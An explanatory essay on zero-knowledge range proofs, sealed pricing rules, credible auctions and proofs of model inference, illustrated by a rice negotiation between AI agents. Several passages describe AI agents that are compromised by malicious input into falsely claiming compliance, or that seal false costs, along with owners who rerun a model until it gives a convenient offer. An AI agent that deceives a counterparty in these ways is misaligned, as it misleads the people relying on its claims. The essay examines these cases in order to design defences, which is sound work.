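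The protocol is also zero-knowledge, because someone who doesn't know x can write a valid-looking record by working backwards. They can, for example, choose e = 2 and z = 4 first. Then 2⁴ = 16 and 13² leaves a remainder of 8, so a must be 2, since 2 × 8 = 16. The record passes the check even though its author never used x = 7. A live exchange is convincing only because the verifier chooses e after seeing a.

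### Removing the conversation

Agents may not be able to wait for a live challenge, and an auditor may want to check the proof months later. The Fiat–Shamir method replaces the verifier's challenge with a hash that the prover computes, e = Hash(statement || context || a). Working backwards from a chosen e doesn't help the prover, because changing a changes e. The proof becomes a single message that anyone can check.

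The prover can now make failed attempts in private, trying one value of a after another until the hash gives a convenient challenge. With eleven possible challenges this would take about eleven tries, so the number of challenges has to be enormous.

Bünz, Bootle and colleagues (2017) warn in *Bulletproofs* that a prover can prove false statements if the hash leaves out the statement being proved. In Schnorr's protocol, that statement is that the prover knows the secret behind y. If y is not in the hash, a dishonest prover can pick a and z, hash a to get e, and then calculate a y that passes the check without knowing the secret behind it. Hashing the context as well, such as an order number, prevents someone from reusing a valid proof for another purpose.

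### From a commitment to a range proof

A Schnorr proof shows that someone knows a number, but the rice buyer wants to know how large the number is. Proofs about a number's size usually start with the Pedersen commitment, which appeared earlier as c = gᵐhʳ. On an elliptic curve, adding points replaces multiplying numbers, so the commitment becomes C = vG + rH. Here v is the hidden value, r is a random number that acts as the salt, and G and H are fixed public points on the curve.

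Let g = 2 and h = 3, again modulo 23. Committing to v = 4 with r = 2 gives 2⁴ × 3² = 144, which leaves a remainder of 6. Committing to v = 7 with r = 3 gives 2⁷ × 3³ = 3,456, which also leaves 6. Each v from 0 to 10 has exactly one r in the same range that produces 6, so the commitment reveals nothing about v, even to someone with unlimited computing power.

Those other openings also exist for the sender, and the commitment is binding only because the sender can't find them. A sender who knew that 3 = 2⁸ could calculate them easily, so binding depends on nobody knowing the discrete logarithm of h. Neither side should be free to choose h alone, because it might pick one whose logarithm it knows. Bünz and colleagues suggest using a hash function to generate such points from a short seed.

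Anyone can also add and subtract Pedersen commitments without opening them. If C commits to the seller's floor v, in cents, the buyer can compute 150G − C. This equals (150 − v)G − rH, which is a commitment to the hidden difference d = 150 − v. The seller then has to show that d is not negative.

The arithmetic wraps round, as on a clock, where two hours before twelve is ten, so negative numbers appear as very large positive ones. If the floor were $1.70, d would be −20, which would appear as a number more than 70 digits long. The seller therefore proves that d fits in, say, eight bits, which puts it between 0 and 255. It must prove the same about v, or a floor of minus five cents would pass. Together the two range proofs show that v is between 0 and 150.

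With a floor of $1.00, d is 50, or 00110010 in binary. The seller commits to each bit separately. The buyer can multiply these commitments by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, add them, and check that the total matches the commitment to d. The seller still has to prove that each hidden bit is 0 or 1 without revealing which.

The seller proves that a committed bit is 0 or 1 by combining two Schnorr proofs. If the bit is 0, its commitment is H times a number the seller knows. If the bit is 1, the same is true of the commitment minus G. The seller gives a real proof for the true case and fakes the other by choosing its challenge in advance and working backwards. The two challenges must add up to the hash, so the seller can choose only one of them in advance. At least one proof must therefore be real, but the buyer can't tell which.

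This method needs a separate proof for every bit. In Gopalakrishna's tests, a 32-bit range proof made this way was 28.3 kilobytes long and took 749 milliseconds to generate. Bulletproofs, the method of Bünz and colleagues, produces much smaller proofs. It turns the range proof into a list of equations, using the fact that b is 0 or 1 exactly when b(b − 1) = 0. Random weights combine these into one equation, which would almost certainly fail if any of the originals did. The combined equation involves two long lists of numbers, which the prover repeatedly folds in half, sending two short items each time. An n-bit proof needs 2 log₂(n) + 9 items, so a 32-bit proof has 19 items of 32 bytes each, or 608 bytes.

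### A proof gateway between agents

Gopalakrishna used these proofs to build a gateway for agents that work in different departments of one company. An agent that needs to know whether an order complies with policy usually has to either receive the order itself, which exposes the client's data, or trust another agent's claim that it complies. Trusting the claim is risky because malicious text in the other agent's input can cause it to claim compliance.

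In the case study, a trading agent wants to place an order worth $7.35 million for a retail client. A risk agent must establish that the order is within the client's $10 million cap.

1. A governance team writes the rule (the amount in cents must not exceed 10⁹), gives it a version number and signs it.
2. The gateway, a small program that contains no language model, issues a single-use number for this order, this pair of agents and this version of the rule.
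3. A proving program located beside the order data commits to the amount and makes the proof, with all those details in the Fiat–Shamir hash.
4. The gateway checks the proof against the signed rule and logs the result. The risk agent receives "allow" but never sees the amount.

A 608-byte proof for a single 32-bit range took 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 millisecond to check on one virtual processor. The cap requires two ranges, one for the amount and one for the difference between the cap and the amount. By Bünz and colleagues' formula, a combined proof for both would take 672 bytes. A delay of milliseconds would hardly matter to an agent that spends seconds writing a reply.

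The gateway rejected valid proofs that the tester had reused with a different order, single-use number or version of the rule, because each change produces a different challenge. It also rejected altered proofs. When the order was worth $12.5 million, the honest proving program produced no proof, because the statement was false. A dishonest prover tried to pass off a 2 as a bit, which would have let it exceed the range, and failed in all 2,000 attempts. Gopalakrishna treats this as a check on the software and relies on the underlying mathematics for security. That is sensible, because 2,000 attempts would have about an 80% chance of missing a flaw that let through one false proof in 10,000.

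The gateway also rejected rules that lacked the governance team's signature. If agents could write their own rules, a compromised agent could register a cap of 2³¹ cents, about $21.5 million, and produce a valid proof for the $12.5 million order. Two firms haggling over rice have no shared governance team, so the buyer has to choose the statement to be proved or agree on it with the seller. Otherwise the seller could prove that its cost is above ten cents and present this as evidence of a high cost.

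The system has to refuse any order that arrives without a proof, because otherwise an agent could avoid the rule by placing orders another way. It also has to ensure that the order it carries out is the one it approved. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) distinguishes evidence that a request complies with policy from evidence of what the agent then did. Its model includes a hash of the requested action in the proof. The system that executes the order would still need to check the order it receives against that hash.

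Zero knowledge also does not cover what people can learn from the questions. Gopalakrishna notes that a burst of cap checks reveals trading activity even though each amount stays hidden. In a negotiation, the buyer could ask whether the seller's floor is at most $1.50, then at most $1.25 or $1.75 depending on the answer, and so on. With seven questions, the buyer could find any floor between $1.00 and $2.00 to the exact cent. Refusing to answer might reveal as much as a proof would. The seller can limit what the buyer learns by agreeing beforehand to prove only one statement. The buyer's choice of $1.50 also hints at what it is willing to pay.

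### The source-integrity gap

A range proof does not show that a sealed number matches the real record. Like the card player who added a black card to the deck, a seller's agent can seal a false cost and still prove a fact about it. If the invoice lists a cost of $1.00 and the agent seals $1.60, the agent can prove that the sealed cost is at least $1.50, but the buyer would be wrong to take this as a fact about the invoice.

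The gap doesn't arise when the hidden value is a choice. If an auction's rules define the sealed number as the bid, a proof about that number is a proof about the bid. A floor price is less clear-cut. The rules could hold an agent to a sealed floor of $1.50, but there may be no record of the lowest price its owner would really accept.

When the hidden value is a fact, someone other than the agent has to vouch for it. Gopalakrishna prefers to run the proving program beside the system that holds the record, so that the agent never handles the value. That system would also sign the commitment. Alternatively, the system can give the agent the value with a signature covering the commitment's opening, and the agent can make the proof. Either arrangement helps within a company, where a risk department may trust the order database more than the trading agent.

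A rice buyer has little reason to trust the seller's own accounts. An invoice signed by the wholesaler would be better evidence, and the seller could prove that the signed price is at least $1.50 without revealing the exact price. But the seller could still pick the most expensive of several invoices, or leave out a rebate it received later. Attested hardware helps by confirming which program read a record, but it can't show that the record is accurate or complete.

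Gopalakrishna calls source integrity, rather than the computation needed to make proofs, the main limitation of systems like this. Four of the five related systems in the study's comparison don't address the problem, and the fifth relies on a trusted recorder.

### Why fairness is hard to prove

A proof system works with equations, so someone has to translate a policy into arithmetic. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) describes a method that gives true statements the value 0 and false ones a positive value. The statement "x equals y" becomes (x − y)². "And" becomes addition, because a sum of such values is 0 only if every term is 0. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is 0 if any factor is 0.

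Take the rule that the price must be $1.50 and the quantity must be one or two kilograms. With the price p in cents and the quantity q in kilograms, it becomes:

(p − 150)² + (q − 1)²(q − 2)²

Two kilograms at $1.50 gives 0, so the offer complies. Two kilograms at $1.60 gives 100, so it doesn't.

"This offer is fair" can't be translated this way until someone decides which numbers make it fair. If fairness means an equal gain for both sides, the price p must be halfway between the seller's reservation price s and the buyer's reservation price b, so 2p = s + b. The agents could prove that this equation holds for sealed values of s and b. But someone else might judge fairness by the market price, or by how badly the buyer needs the rice. As Gabbay points out, a valid certificate doesn't show that the specification was the right one.

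The source-integrity gap also affects this proof. If the seller seals $1.60 instead of $1.00 and the buyer seals its true $2.00, the halfway price rises from $1.50 to $1.80, and the agents can still prove that $1.80 satisfies the formula.

They could instead ask a language model whether the offer is fair. Gopalakrishna's gateway could record what the model read and what it answered, but this would not make the judgment provable. Even a proof that a particular model gave the answer would not show that the answer was right.

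### How long a commitment stays safe

All these schemes rely on some problem being too hard to solve. They fail in different ways if the problem turns out to be easier than expected.

| Scheme | What keeps the value hidden | What prevents cheating | If the protection against cheating fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salted hash | A long salt and a hash that is hard to reverse | Nobody can find two texts with the same hash | A sender can prepare new commitments that open to two values |
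| Pedersen commitment | The mathematics, whatever computing power anyone has | Nobody can compute the discrete logarithm of H | A sender can open old and new commitments to any value |
| Bulletproofs range proof | The mathematics, as above | Discrete logarithms are hard, and the hash gives unpredictable challenges | A prover can make false proofs that pass |

Once a sender can find pairs of texts with the same hash, its new hash commitments are less secure than its old ones. It can prepare such a pair before making a new commitment, but changing a commitment the buyer already holds is harder, because the sender must find a second text that matches that particular hash. With Pedersen commitments, a sender who can compute discrete logarithms can open even a commitment from years ago to a different value, just as the seller in the small example could open 6 as either 4 or 7.

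The danger therefore lasts from sealing until opening. A later attack doesn't change the outcome of an auction whose bids everyone has already opened and recorded. If nobody ever opens the value, the danger has no natural end. If the buyer received a proof before any attack was possible, that proof is still good evidence, but the buyer may have to show when it arrived, since a later forgery could look the same.

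Bünz and colleagues describe how the sender can choose which property fails. Also publishing rG fixes r, and therefore v, permanently, but anyone who can compute discrete logarithms could then recover r from rG and work out v. A rice seller might accept this, because a floor price matters little after the sale. The client in the gateway study might prefer not to publish rG, so that the size of an order stays secret for good even if the proof about it later becomes worthless.

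A large enough quantum computer could compute discrete logarithms. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), from Google's Quantum AI group and others, estimates how large. It reports a quantum circuit that performs a key step of this computation on one widely used elliptic curve with at most 1,175 error-corrected qubits. The group kept the circuit secret but published its SHA-256 hash and a zero-knowledge proof that the circuit stays within the stated size and gives correct results on 9,024 test inputs. The hash determined those inputs, so the group could not pick easy ones.

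Software errors can defeat a proof system even when its mathematics is correct. In *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits reports making a false proof that Google's checking program accepted because of programming errors. Google has since fixed the errors.

The usual security proof for Fiat–Shamir treats the hash as a perfectly random function, which no real hash is. In 2025, researchers showed that this gap could make some proof systems in practical use accept false statements, whatever hash they used. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025) calls the situations "highly contrived" but says the result rules out any general proof that the method is secure. Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, extends the attack to systems where a program generates the statement and the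 cheater controls the program. The remedy is to compute the first challenge from the generated statement instead of from the program. A fixed statement such as v ≤ cap, written by someone other than the agent, gives a cheater much less opportunity for such attacks.

Users may not find out promptly that an assumption has failed. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods, so readers cannot tell from the statement whether the weaknesses affect discrete logarithms, hash functions or neither. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, are not affected. Both companies plan to finish moving their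 systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and, according to the statement, have always existed. If they affect some kind of commitment, old commitments of that kind are as vulnerable as new ones. Someone who knew the method could open an old commitment to a different value, and the opening would pass all of the receiver's checks.

*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out the US standards agency's plan for replacing vulnerable algorithms with new ones for digital signatures and for agreeing on encryption keys. The new algorithms do not replace Pedersen commitments or range proofs, so adopting them will not by itself fix an agent's commitments. Proof systems based on hashes do not rely on discrete logarithms, but their proofs have tended to be much larger. In 2017, Bünz and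 colleagues compared a hash-based proof of more than 200 kilobytes with a Bulletproof of about one kilobyte for a calculation of the same size.

An agent can reduce the risk by opening its commitments soon after the deal. It can also seal the same value twice, once with a Pedersen commitment and once with a hash and a separate salt, and agree that an opening counts only if it matches both. The agent would then have to break both schemes to change the value. The second seal protects only values that the agent eventually opens. If the agent never opens the floor price, the buyer can't check that both commitments hold the same value, and the range proof still depends on discrete logarithms alone.

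## Committing to a hidden pricing or auction rule

A range proof covers one hidden number, but a seller may want to hide its whole pricing rule and still convince buyers that it won't change the rule after hearing from them. Goethe tried something similar in 1797, when he offered the epic poem *Hermann and Dorothea* to the Berlin publisher Vieweg. Tietzel and Moldovanu (1997) quote the terms from his letter. Goethe would leave a sealed note of his demand with a go-between, Counsel Böttiger, and Vieweg would then make an offer. If the offer was below the demand, Goethe would take the note back unopened and end the talks. Otherwise, Vieweg would pay only the sum in the note.

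Under these terms, Vieweg's best offer was exactly what the poem was worth to him, because the offer decided whether he got the poem but not what he paid. If it was worth 300 gold coins to him, offering 250 could not lower the price, and he would lose the poem if the price in the note was 280. Goethe would also have learned from an honest offer how much a publisher valued his work.

But Böttiger wrote to Vieweg that he could not bid under 200 Friedrichs d'or, and Vieweg bid 200, the sum in the note. According to Conversable Economist's *How Goethe turned a publishing negotiation into a second price auction* (2020), this was three or four times the usual fee for a popular author. So Goethe got his price but did not find out how much more Vieweg would have paid. The poem was a best-seller, and Vieweg kept printing it until 1830 without paying Goethe again.

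Goethe needed a go-between because a seller can easily change a price that nobody else has seen. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) shows how to replace the go-between with cryptography.

### Fixing a rule without disclosing it

In economics, a mechanism is a rule that turns people's reports into an outcome. In Goethe's mechanism, the report was Vieweg's offer, and the outcome was either a sale at the price in the note or no sale. Sellers usually commit to a mechanism by publishing it, but this can reveal information they want to keep private. Suppose everyone knows that the rice seller thinks the buyer is equally likely to value a kilogram at any amount from $0 to $2. The most profitable price for a seller with cost c is then (2 + c)/2, so a published price of $1.50 reveals a cost of $1.00.

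In the protocol of Canetti and colleagues, the seller publishes a cryptographic commitment to the mechanism, with a zero-knowledge proof that the mechanism has certain properties. After the buyers report their values, the seller announces the outcome and proves that the committed mechanism produces it from those reports. The seller never opens the commitment.

The seller usually proves that the hidden rule has two properties, individual rationality and incentive compatibility. Individual rationality means an honest participant never expects to do worse by taking part than by staying out. Incentive compatibility means nobody can gain by misreporting. The seller could also prove any other property it can state formally, such as compliance with a precisely worded regulation.

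Two of the protocol's four requirements, committing and hiding, protect the buyers and the seller from each other. The protocol is "committing" if a seller with limited computing power must fix a suitable mechanism before it hears any reports. The probability that the seller can announce an outcome other than that mechanism's and still pass every check must be at most a tiny number, ε. The protocol is "hiding" if a buyer with limited computing power, shown the commitments to two suitable mechanisms in random order, cannot correctly guess which is which with probability above ½ + ε. If both mechanisms would give the same outcome for the same reports, this must remain true after the buyer has seen every message.

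The other two requirements make the protocol usable. It is "implementing" if a seller who follows it always passes the checks and gets the outcome its mechanism specifies. It is "computationally unobtrusive" if honest participants do little more work than they would with a published mechanism, even when the protocol must withstand a cheater with far more computing power.

The main theorem is that a protocol meeting all four requirements exists for every mechanism and any number of participants, provided that certain mathematical problems are hard. Any one of four sets of assumptions is enough, including one based on RSA encryption and one based on the learning with errors problem. The mechanism can be very complicated. For example, a school-matching authority could hide which of several well-known matching methods it uses.

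A failed check shows that the seller broke its commitment, but it does not force the seller to deliver the rice. The commitment is ex post verifiable, and a court, a trading platform or the seller's customers still have to impose the penalty.

### A hidden price in three bits

The paper's simplest example is Goethe's offer without Böttiger. Suppose the rice seller numbers its possible prices from 0 to 7, in steps of 25 cents, and chooses number 6 ($1.50), which is 110 in binary. The seller commits to each bit separately, using two public numbers, g = 2 and h = 3, and multiplication modulo 23. It commits to a 0 by raising 2 to a random power and to a 1 by raising 3 to a random power.

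| Bit | Random power | Calculation | Seller sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3⁴ = 81 | 12 |
| 1 | 2 | 3² = 9 | 9 |
| 0 | 6 | 2⁶ = 64 | 18 |

The buyer can't read the bits, because each of these numbers is a power of both 2 and 3 modulo 23. For example, 2¹⁰ and 3⁴ both leave a remainder of 12 when divided by 23. As with a Pedersen commitment, the seller could open a bit as either 0 or 1 only by computing a discrete logarithm.

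The buyer now states what the rice is worth to it. If it states 7, or $1.75, the seller reveals the price and the three powers. The buyer redoes the calculations and pays $1.50.

Suppose the buyer instead states 4, or $1.00. There is no sale, and the seller has to prove that its price is at least 5, which is 101 in binary. A three-bit number is at least 101 exactly when its first bit is 1 and at least one of the other two bits is 1. The seller therefore proves two things:

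1. It knows which power of 3 gives 12, so the first bit is 1.
2. It knows which power of 3 gives either 9 or 18, so the second or third bit is 1.

For the second step, the seller combines a real Schnorr proof with a faked one, as in a range proof, so the buyer can't tell which of the two bits is 1. The buyer learns only that the price is 5, 6 or 7. The same method works for longer numbers. Wherever the minimum has a 1, the price must have a 1 in the same place or in an earlier place where the minimum has a 0.

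As with any sealed choice, the seller can't raise the price after hearing what the rice is worth to the buyer. Only the seller knows the price, so no one else can leak it as Böttiger did. A smartwatch can handle the calculations. Canetti and colleagues consider the framework sound for AI agents as well as for perfectly rational humans. People would have to trust software to check the proofs, as they already trust their browsers to encrypt web pages.

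Even when the sale fails, the seller learns that the rice is worth $1.00 to the buyer. If the seller can then make a second offer, the buyer has a reason to understate that value the first time. Honest reporting is the buyer's best policy only if the seller ends the negotiation after a failed sale, as Goethe said he would.

### Proving that honesty pays

With a single hidden price, honest reporting is always best for the buyer, so the seller doesn't need to prove anything about incentives. Canetti and colleagues also describe a mechanism where the seller does need such a proof. The seller offers a 50% chance of getting an item for s₁, and the remaining 50% for a further s₂. A buyer who reports a value v gets nothing if v/2 is below s₁. Otherwise, the buyer gets the 50% chance if v/2 is below s₂, and gets the item for certain if v/2 is at least s₂.

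Suppose the seller's sealed prices are s₁ = $3 for the first half of an item and s₂ = $1 for the second. A buyer who values the whole item at $5 and says so gets nothing, because half the item is worth only $2.50 to it, less than s₁. If it claims a value of $6 instead, it gets the whole item for $4 and gains $1. Lying helps because the first half costs more than the second. Reporting the true value is always best for the buyer if and only if s₁ ≤ s₂, and the seller can prove that this condition holds without revealing either price.

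A seller can keep parts of its pricing rule hidden even after a sale. Suppose it offers rice at $4 and beans at $5 to a buyer who wants only one of them and values them at $7 and $6. The buyer gets the rice and gains $3, but needs proof that the beans would not have been a better deal. The seller proves that the beans' price is at least $3 without revealing that it is $5.

The seller can even hide the item's price. Instead of charging $6, it can charge $8 with probability ¾ and nothing otherwise, which averages $6. Both sides contribute random numbers to the draw, so neither can rig it, and the buyer sees only whether it has to pay.

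### Honestly run but unfavourable

None of these proofs shows that the buyer is getting a good deal. Every fixed price is individually rational and incentive compatible, because the buyer can always decline and gains nothing by lying. If the rice is worth $2.00 to the buyer, a sealed price of $1.99 passes the same checks as a sealed price of $1.01. The buyer could ask for further proof that the price is at most $1.50, but the seller may refuse.

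The proofs also don't help a buyer choose between two sellers that have each committed to a hidden price. Canetti and colleagues leave this problem open, although they think cryptography could solve it. They exclude cases where an inspector has to judge whether a mechanism respects the spirit of a law, because there is no precise statement to prove.

Employers could use the method to hide contract terms from their staff. In one extension, a firm hires someone for a fixed share of its net revenue and proves that the expected wage compensates the worker for their effort. The worker eventually learns their wage and the firm's revenue before costs, but not their share or the firm's costs. Canetti and colleagues mention that this would let a firm hire several people without letting them compare terms. The firm would keep to every contract, but its staff would have less information to bargain with.

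### Invented bids

The hidden-price method also works in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The seller can seal a reserve price, below which it will not sell. If the reserve is $4 and the bids are $7 and $2, the winner pays $4 and the seller opens the reserve. If the bids are instead $7 and $5, the winner pays $5 and the seller proves only that the reserve is at most $5.

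The proof shows that the price follows from the list of bids, but not that a real buyer sent each one. If the seller sent the $5 bid itself under another name, the proof would still pass. This risk is greater among software agents because, as *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) points out, fake identities are harder to rule out among them than among people.

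Human auctioneers cheat in this way too. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) mentions an auctioneer in Connecticut who took bids by post. His wife discovered that he had charged a trusting elderly customer the full amount of the customer's bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was much lower. The large auction houses may legally call out fake bids, known as chandelier bids. In a 2023 antitrust suit, the US Department of Justice accused Google of manipulating its online advertising auctions.

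Akbarpour and Li study cheating that no single bidder can detect. If someone bids $100 and the auctioneer charges them $99, an innocent explanation is that someone else bid $99. Akbarpour and Li call a departure from the rules "safe" if everything each bidder sees has such an explanation. An auction is credible if no safe departure would earn the auctioneer more than following the rules.

"Credible Auctions: A Trilemma" proves that an auctioneer has to choose among three desirable properties. The result applies to auctions that maximise the seller's revenue and charge only the winner, where each bidder talks privately to the auctioneer and the bidders' values are independent and follow the same distribution.

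| Auction | One sealed bid each? | Honest bidding is best? | Credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price (the winner pays its own bid) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

A first-price auction is credible because the auctioneer can't change what the winner pays by inventing a rival bid. But a bidder who bids $100 for something worth $100 to them gains nothing by winning, so bidders have to guess how far below their true value to bid. Even so, Ferreira and Weinberg report that major advertising exchanges have switched to first-price auctions because buyers wanted transparency.

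An ascending auction discourages fake bids because the auctioneer doesn't know when the last real bidder will give up. If the auctioneer invents a bid of $1.30 to push up a bidder who has offered $1.20, the bidder may drop out and leave the item unsold. The best reserve price already balances the risk of losing the sale against the gain from a higher price, so using fake bids to push the price above that reserve loses money on average. An ascending auction can take many rounds, however, and some advertising auctions have to finish in milliseconds.

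### Making the lie unprofitable

Ferreira and Weinberg avoid the three-way choice by assuming that the auctioneer can't break a cryptographic commitment. Bidders seal their bids, the auctioneer passes on the sealed bids, and everyone then opens theirs. This takes two rounds regardless of the number of bidders. The fine on unopened bids described earlier is meant to stop the auctioneer from opening only the fake bids that help it. The fine comes out of a deposit and goes to the winner, because an auctioneer that collected its own fines would be paying itself and would not be deterred.

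In their example, the reserve is $1 and the only real bidder values the item at either $1 or $2 with equal probability. An honest auctioneer always receives $1. A dishonest one seals a fake bid of $2. If the real bid is also $2, the auctioneer opens the fake bid, and the real bidder wins the tie but pays $2. If the real bid is $1, the auctioneer leaves the fake bid sealed and collects $1. Its average revenue is $1.50.

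With a $1 fine for leaving a bid sealed, the auctioneer makes nothing when the real bid is $1. Leaving the fake bid sealed brings in $1 but incurs the $1 fine, and opening it means the fake bid wins and there is no sale. The auctioneer's average falls to $1.00, which is what it would have made honestly.

### How large a deposit?

If nobody could value the item above some known maximum, a deposit slightly larger than that maximum always works. But every bidder then has to lock up more money than the item is worth. Whether a smaller deposit is enough depends on how likely very high values are.

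Auction theorists measure this with the virtual value, φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v), where F(v) is the probability that a bidder's value is below v and f(v) is the density of values at v. The best reserve price is the value at which φ reaches zero. The important number for deposits is α, the least amount by which φ rises when v rises by a dollar.

Suppose bidders' values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $1. Then φ(v) = v − 1, so α is 1 and the best reserve is $1. Ferreira and Weinberg prove that whenever α is at least 1, a deposit equal to the reserve is enough for any number of bidders.

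If the probability of a value above v falls only as 1/v², then φ(v) = v/2 and α is ½. A deposit can then only limit the gain from cheating to a small fraction ε of revenue. With n bidders, a deposit of 16n²/ε times the reserve has been proven sufficient, which is 160,000 times the reserve for ten bidders and a limit of 1%. A smaller deposit might work, but a guarantee that requires a deposit this large is of little practical use.

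If the probability that a bidder's value is at least v falls as 1/v, then α is 0 and there may be no deposit large enough to deter fake bids. Suppose there is one such bidder, whose value is at least $1. An honest auctioneer makes $1 on average whatever price it sets. Now suppose the fine is $1 for each bid left sealed, and the auctioneer seals fake bids of $9, $81 and $729. If the real bid is at least $9, the auctioneer opens the fakes that the real bid has reached, sells at the highest of them, and pays the fine on the rest. If the real bid is below $9, it opens all three fakes and makes no sale. Sales bring in $2.78 on average and fines cost $0.21, which leaves $2.57. Raising the fine to $1,000 does not help, because the auctioneer can multiply its fake bids by 1,000. It then sells much less often but still makes $2.57 on average.

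Sun and colleagues see a similar weakness in existing commitment systems, most of which rely on catching and punishing cheats. Penalties work badly when cheating rarely succeeds but pays enormously when it does. The researchers mention incidents in which someone exploited this imbalance and caused losses of $20 million. The problem hardly arises with a sack of rice, because its value to any buyer has an obvious limit.

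### Rising deposits and public bids

Later designs work for a wider range of values. In *Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions*, Essaidi, Ferreira and Weinberg (2022) make the deposit rise with the bidding. Bidders first seal their bids. The auctioneer then announces a series of rising thresholds, and anyone who claims to have bid at least the current threshold must increase their deposit. When at most one bidder is left, everyone reveals their bid, including those who dropped out, and anyone who lied about reaching a threshold forfeits their deposit to the winner.

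A $1 deposit can no longer keep a fake bid of $729 in the auction, because the required deposit keeps rising. The thresholds can also rise quickly. Doubling from $1 to $1,024 takes ten steps, while an ordinary auction with one-cent increases would take more than 100,000. Essaidi and colleagues prove that the design is credible whenever the best price to set for a single buyer is finite. The average number of rounds doesn't grow with the number of bidders, but an individual auction can still take many rounds.

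*Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni, 2023) keeps the two rounds but changes how bidders communicate. The auctioneer can hide one bidder from another when all messages pass through it. It might ask Alice to open her bid before Bob has seen any sign of her, learn that she bid $10, and then show Bob a newly sealed fake bid of $11. Both would think they were in an ordinary auction with one rival.

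If everyone posts their sealed bids where all the others can see them, the auctioneer has to seal its fake bids before anyone opens theirs, so it cannot base them on the opened bids. The bids can be posted on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain jointly. Chitra and colleagues prove that with public messages, whenever α is above 0, there is a deposit size that makes the two-round auction fully credible, without the small allowance for cheating. At α = 0, the auction can still fail to be credible.

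An auctioneer selling several items can also lie about how many it has. A seller with two sacks of rice, for example, could announce three and use a fake bid to win the third itself. Ganesh and Zhang (2025), in *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments*, prove that when messages are public, the deposits already known to work for one item also make this lie unprofitable. They also show that when α is 1, no deposit smaller than the reserve price is enough in general, even for a single item.

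In all these designs, the auctioneer can still enter a fake bid and open it. Because it must choose the fake bid without seeing the real ones, the bid only acts as a higher reserve price, which loses money on average if the announced reserve was already the most profitable one. But a fake bid could still help an auctioneer with goals other than revenue, such as getting the item to a friend. It could open a very high fake bid, end the auction without a real sale, and sell to the friend privately. It would lose no deposit, because it opened every bid.

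Bidders may also be worse off under a credible auction than under some other rule, because the seller sets the reserve price to maximise revenue. If the rice costs the seller $1.00 and the reserve is $1.50, a buyer willing to pay $1.40 cannot buy it, although a sale at any price between $1.00 and $1.40 would have benefited both.

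## Proving which model produced an answer

An auction rule can fit in a few equations, but an AI agent's policy usually includes a language model with billions of numerical weights. Suppose the rice seller says its agent runs on a model that an outside auditor tested and found honest. The buyer sees only the agent's messages and can't tell whether that model wrote them.

Model substitutions and faults are easy to miss. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions tests of companies that serve the open model Kimi K2, in which some companies' versions were only 61–72% similar to a reference version in how they used tools. It also mentions a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes made its model answer English prompts with Thai or Chinese characters. A proof of inference would give the buyer evidence that a specific committed model produced a given output from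 a given input.

### What has to be fixed

An agent has to commit to more than its weights, because two agents with identical weights will bargain differently if one has hidden instructions to accept $1.10 and the other to hold out for $1.80. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists in detail what else a proof has to cover. The main items are below, with examples from the rice negotiation.

| Part of the policy or its input | What the owner could do if it were not fixed |
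|---|---|
| Weights and number format | Use a smaller model, or round the weights more coarsely |
| Hidden instructions | Tell the model to bluff |
| Conversation so far | Remove an earlier promise from the text the model reads |
| Tool results | Give the model an invented market price |
| Sampling rule and random seed | Rerun the model until it makes a convenient offer |
| Stopping rule | Cut the reply off before an awkward sentence |

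The owner can commit once to the weights, instructions, sampling rule and stopping rule. The conversation, tool results and seed change from one answer to the next, so each proof has to cover them separately.

The seed determines the random choice of each token. If the seller's model produces an asking price of $1.80 in one reply out of ten, an owner who chooses the seed needs ten tries on average to get that price, and can then give a valid proof of the reply. Song's system does not prevent this. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) derives the seed from a number the client supplies, so the server can't choose it.

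Tool results need their own evidence, so *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) attaches a further proof to each one. This proof shows either that the result came from a particular website over an encrypted connection or that a particular program computed it. The website's information could still be wrong, so the source-integrity gap remains.

The buyer also needs to know that the committed weights belong to the model the auditor tested. Anyone can check this for an open model by recomputing the Merkle root from the published files, but if the weights are hidden, the auditor has to state which commitment it tested. Song describes an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider fills a nominally huge model with weights that are mostly zeros or follow a simple pattern. The provider's proofs are valid, but the model does far less computation than its size suggests.

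### Replacing fractions with exact integers

Models normally use floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, because rounding removes each small number. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. A graphics processor (GPU) may add in a different order depending on how many other requests it is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a Qwen3 model, always choosing the most likely token, produced 80 different outputs from 1,000 runs of the same prompt.

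Proof systems need one correct answer, so most of them replace the model with an integer version that specifies every rounding step. The integer version is slightly worse than the original. Solberg found that the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B gave the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a set of Wikipedia articles. Integer versions of two newer Qwen3 models scored at most 1.7 percentage points lower than the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

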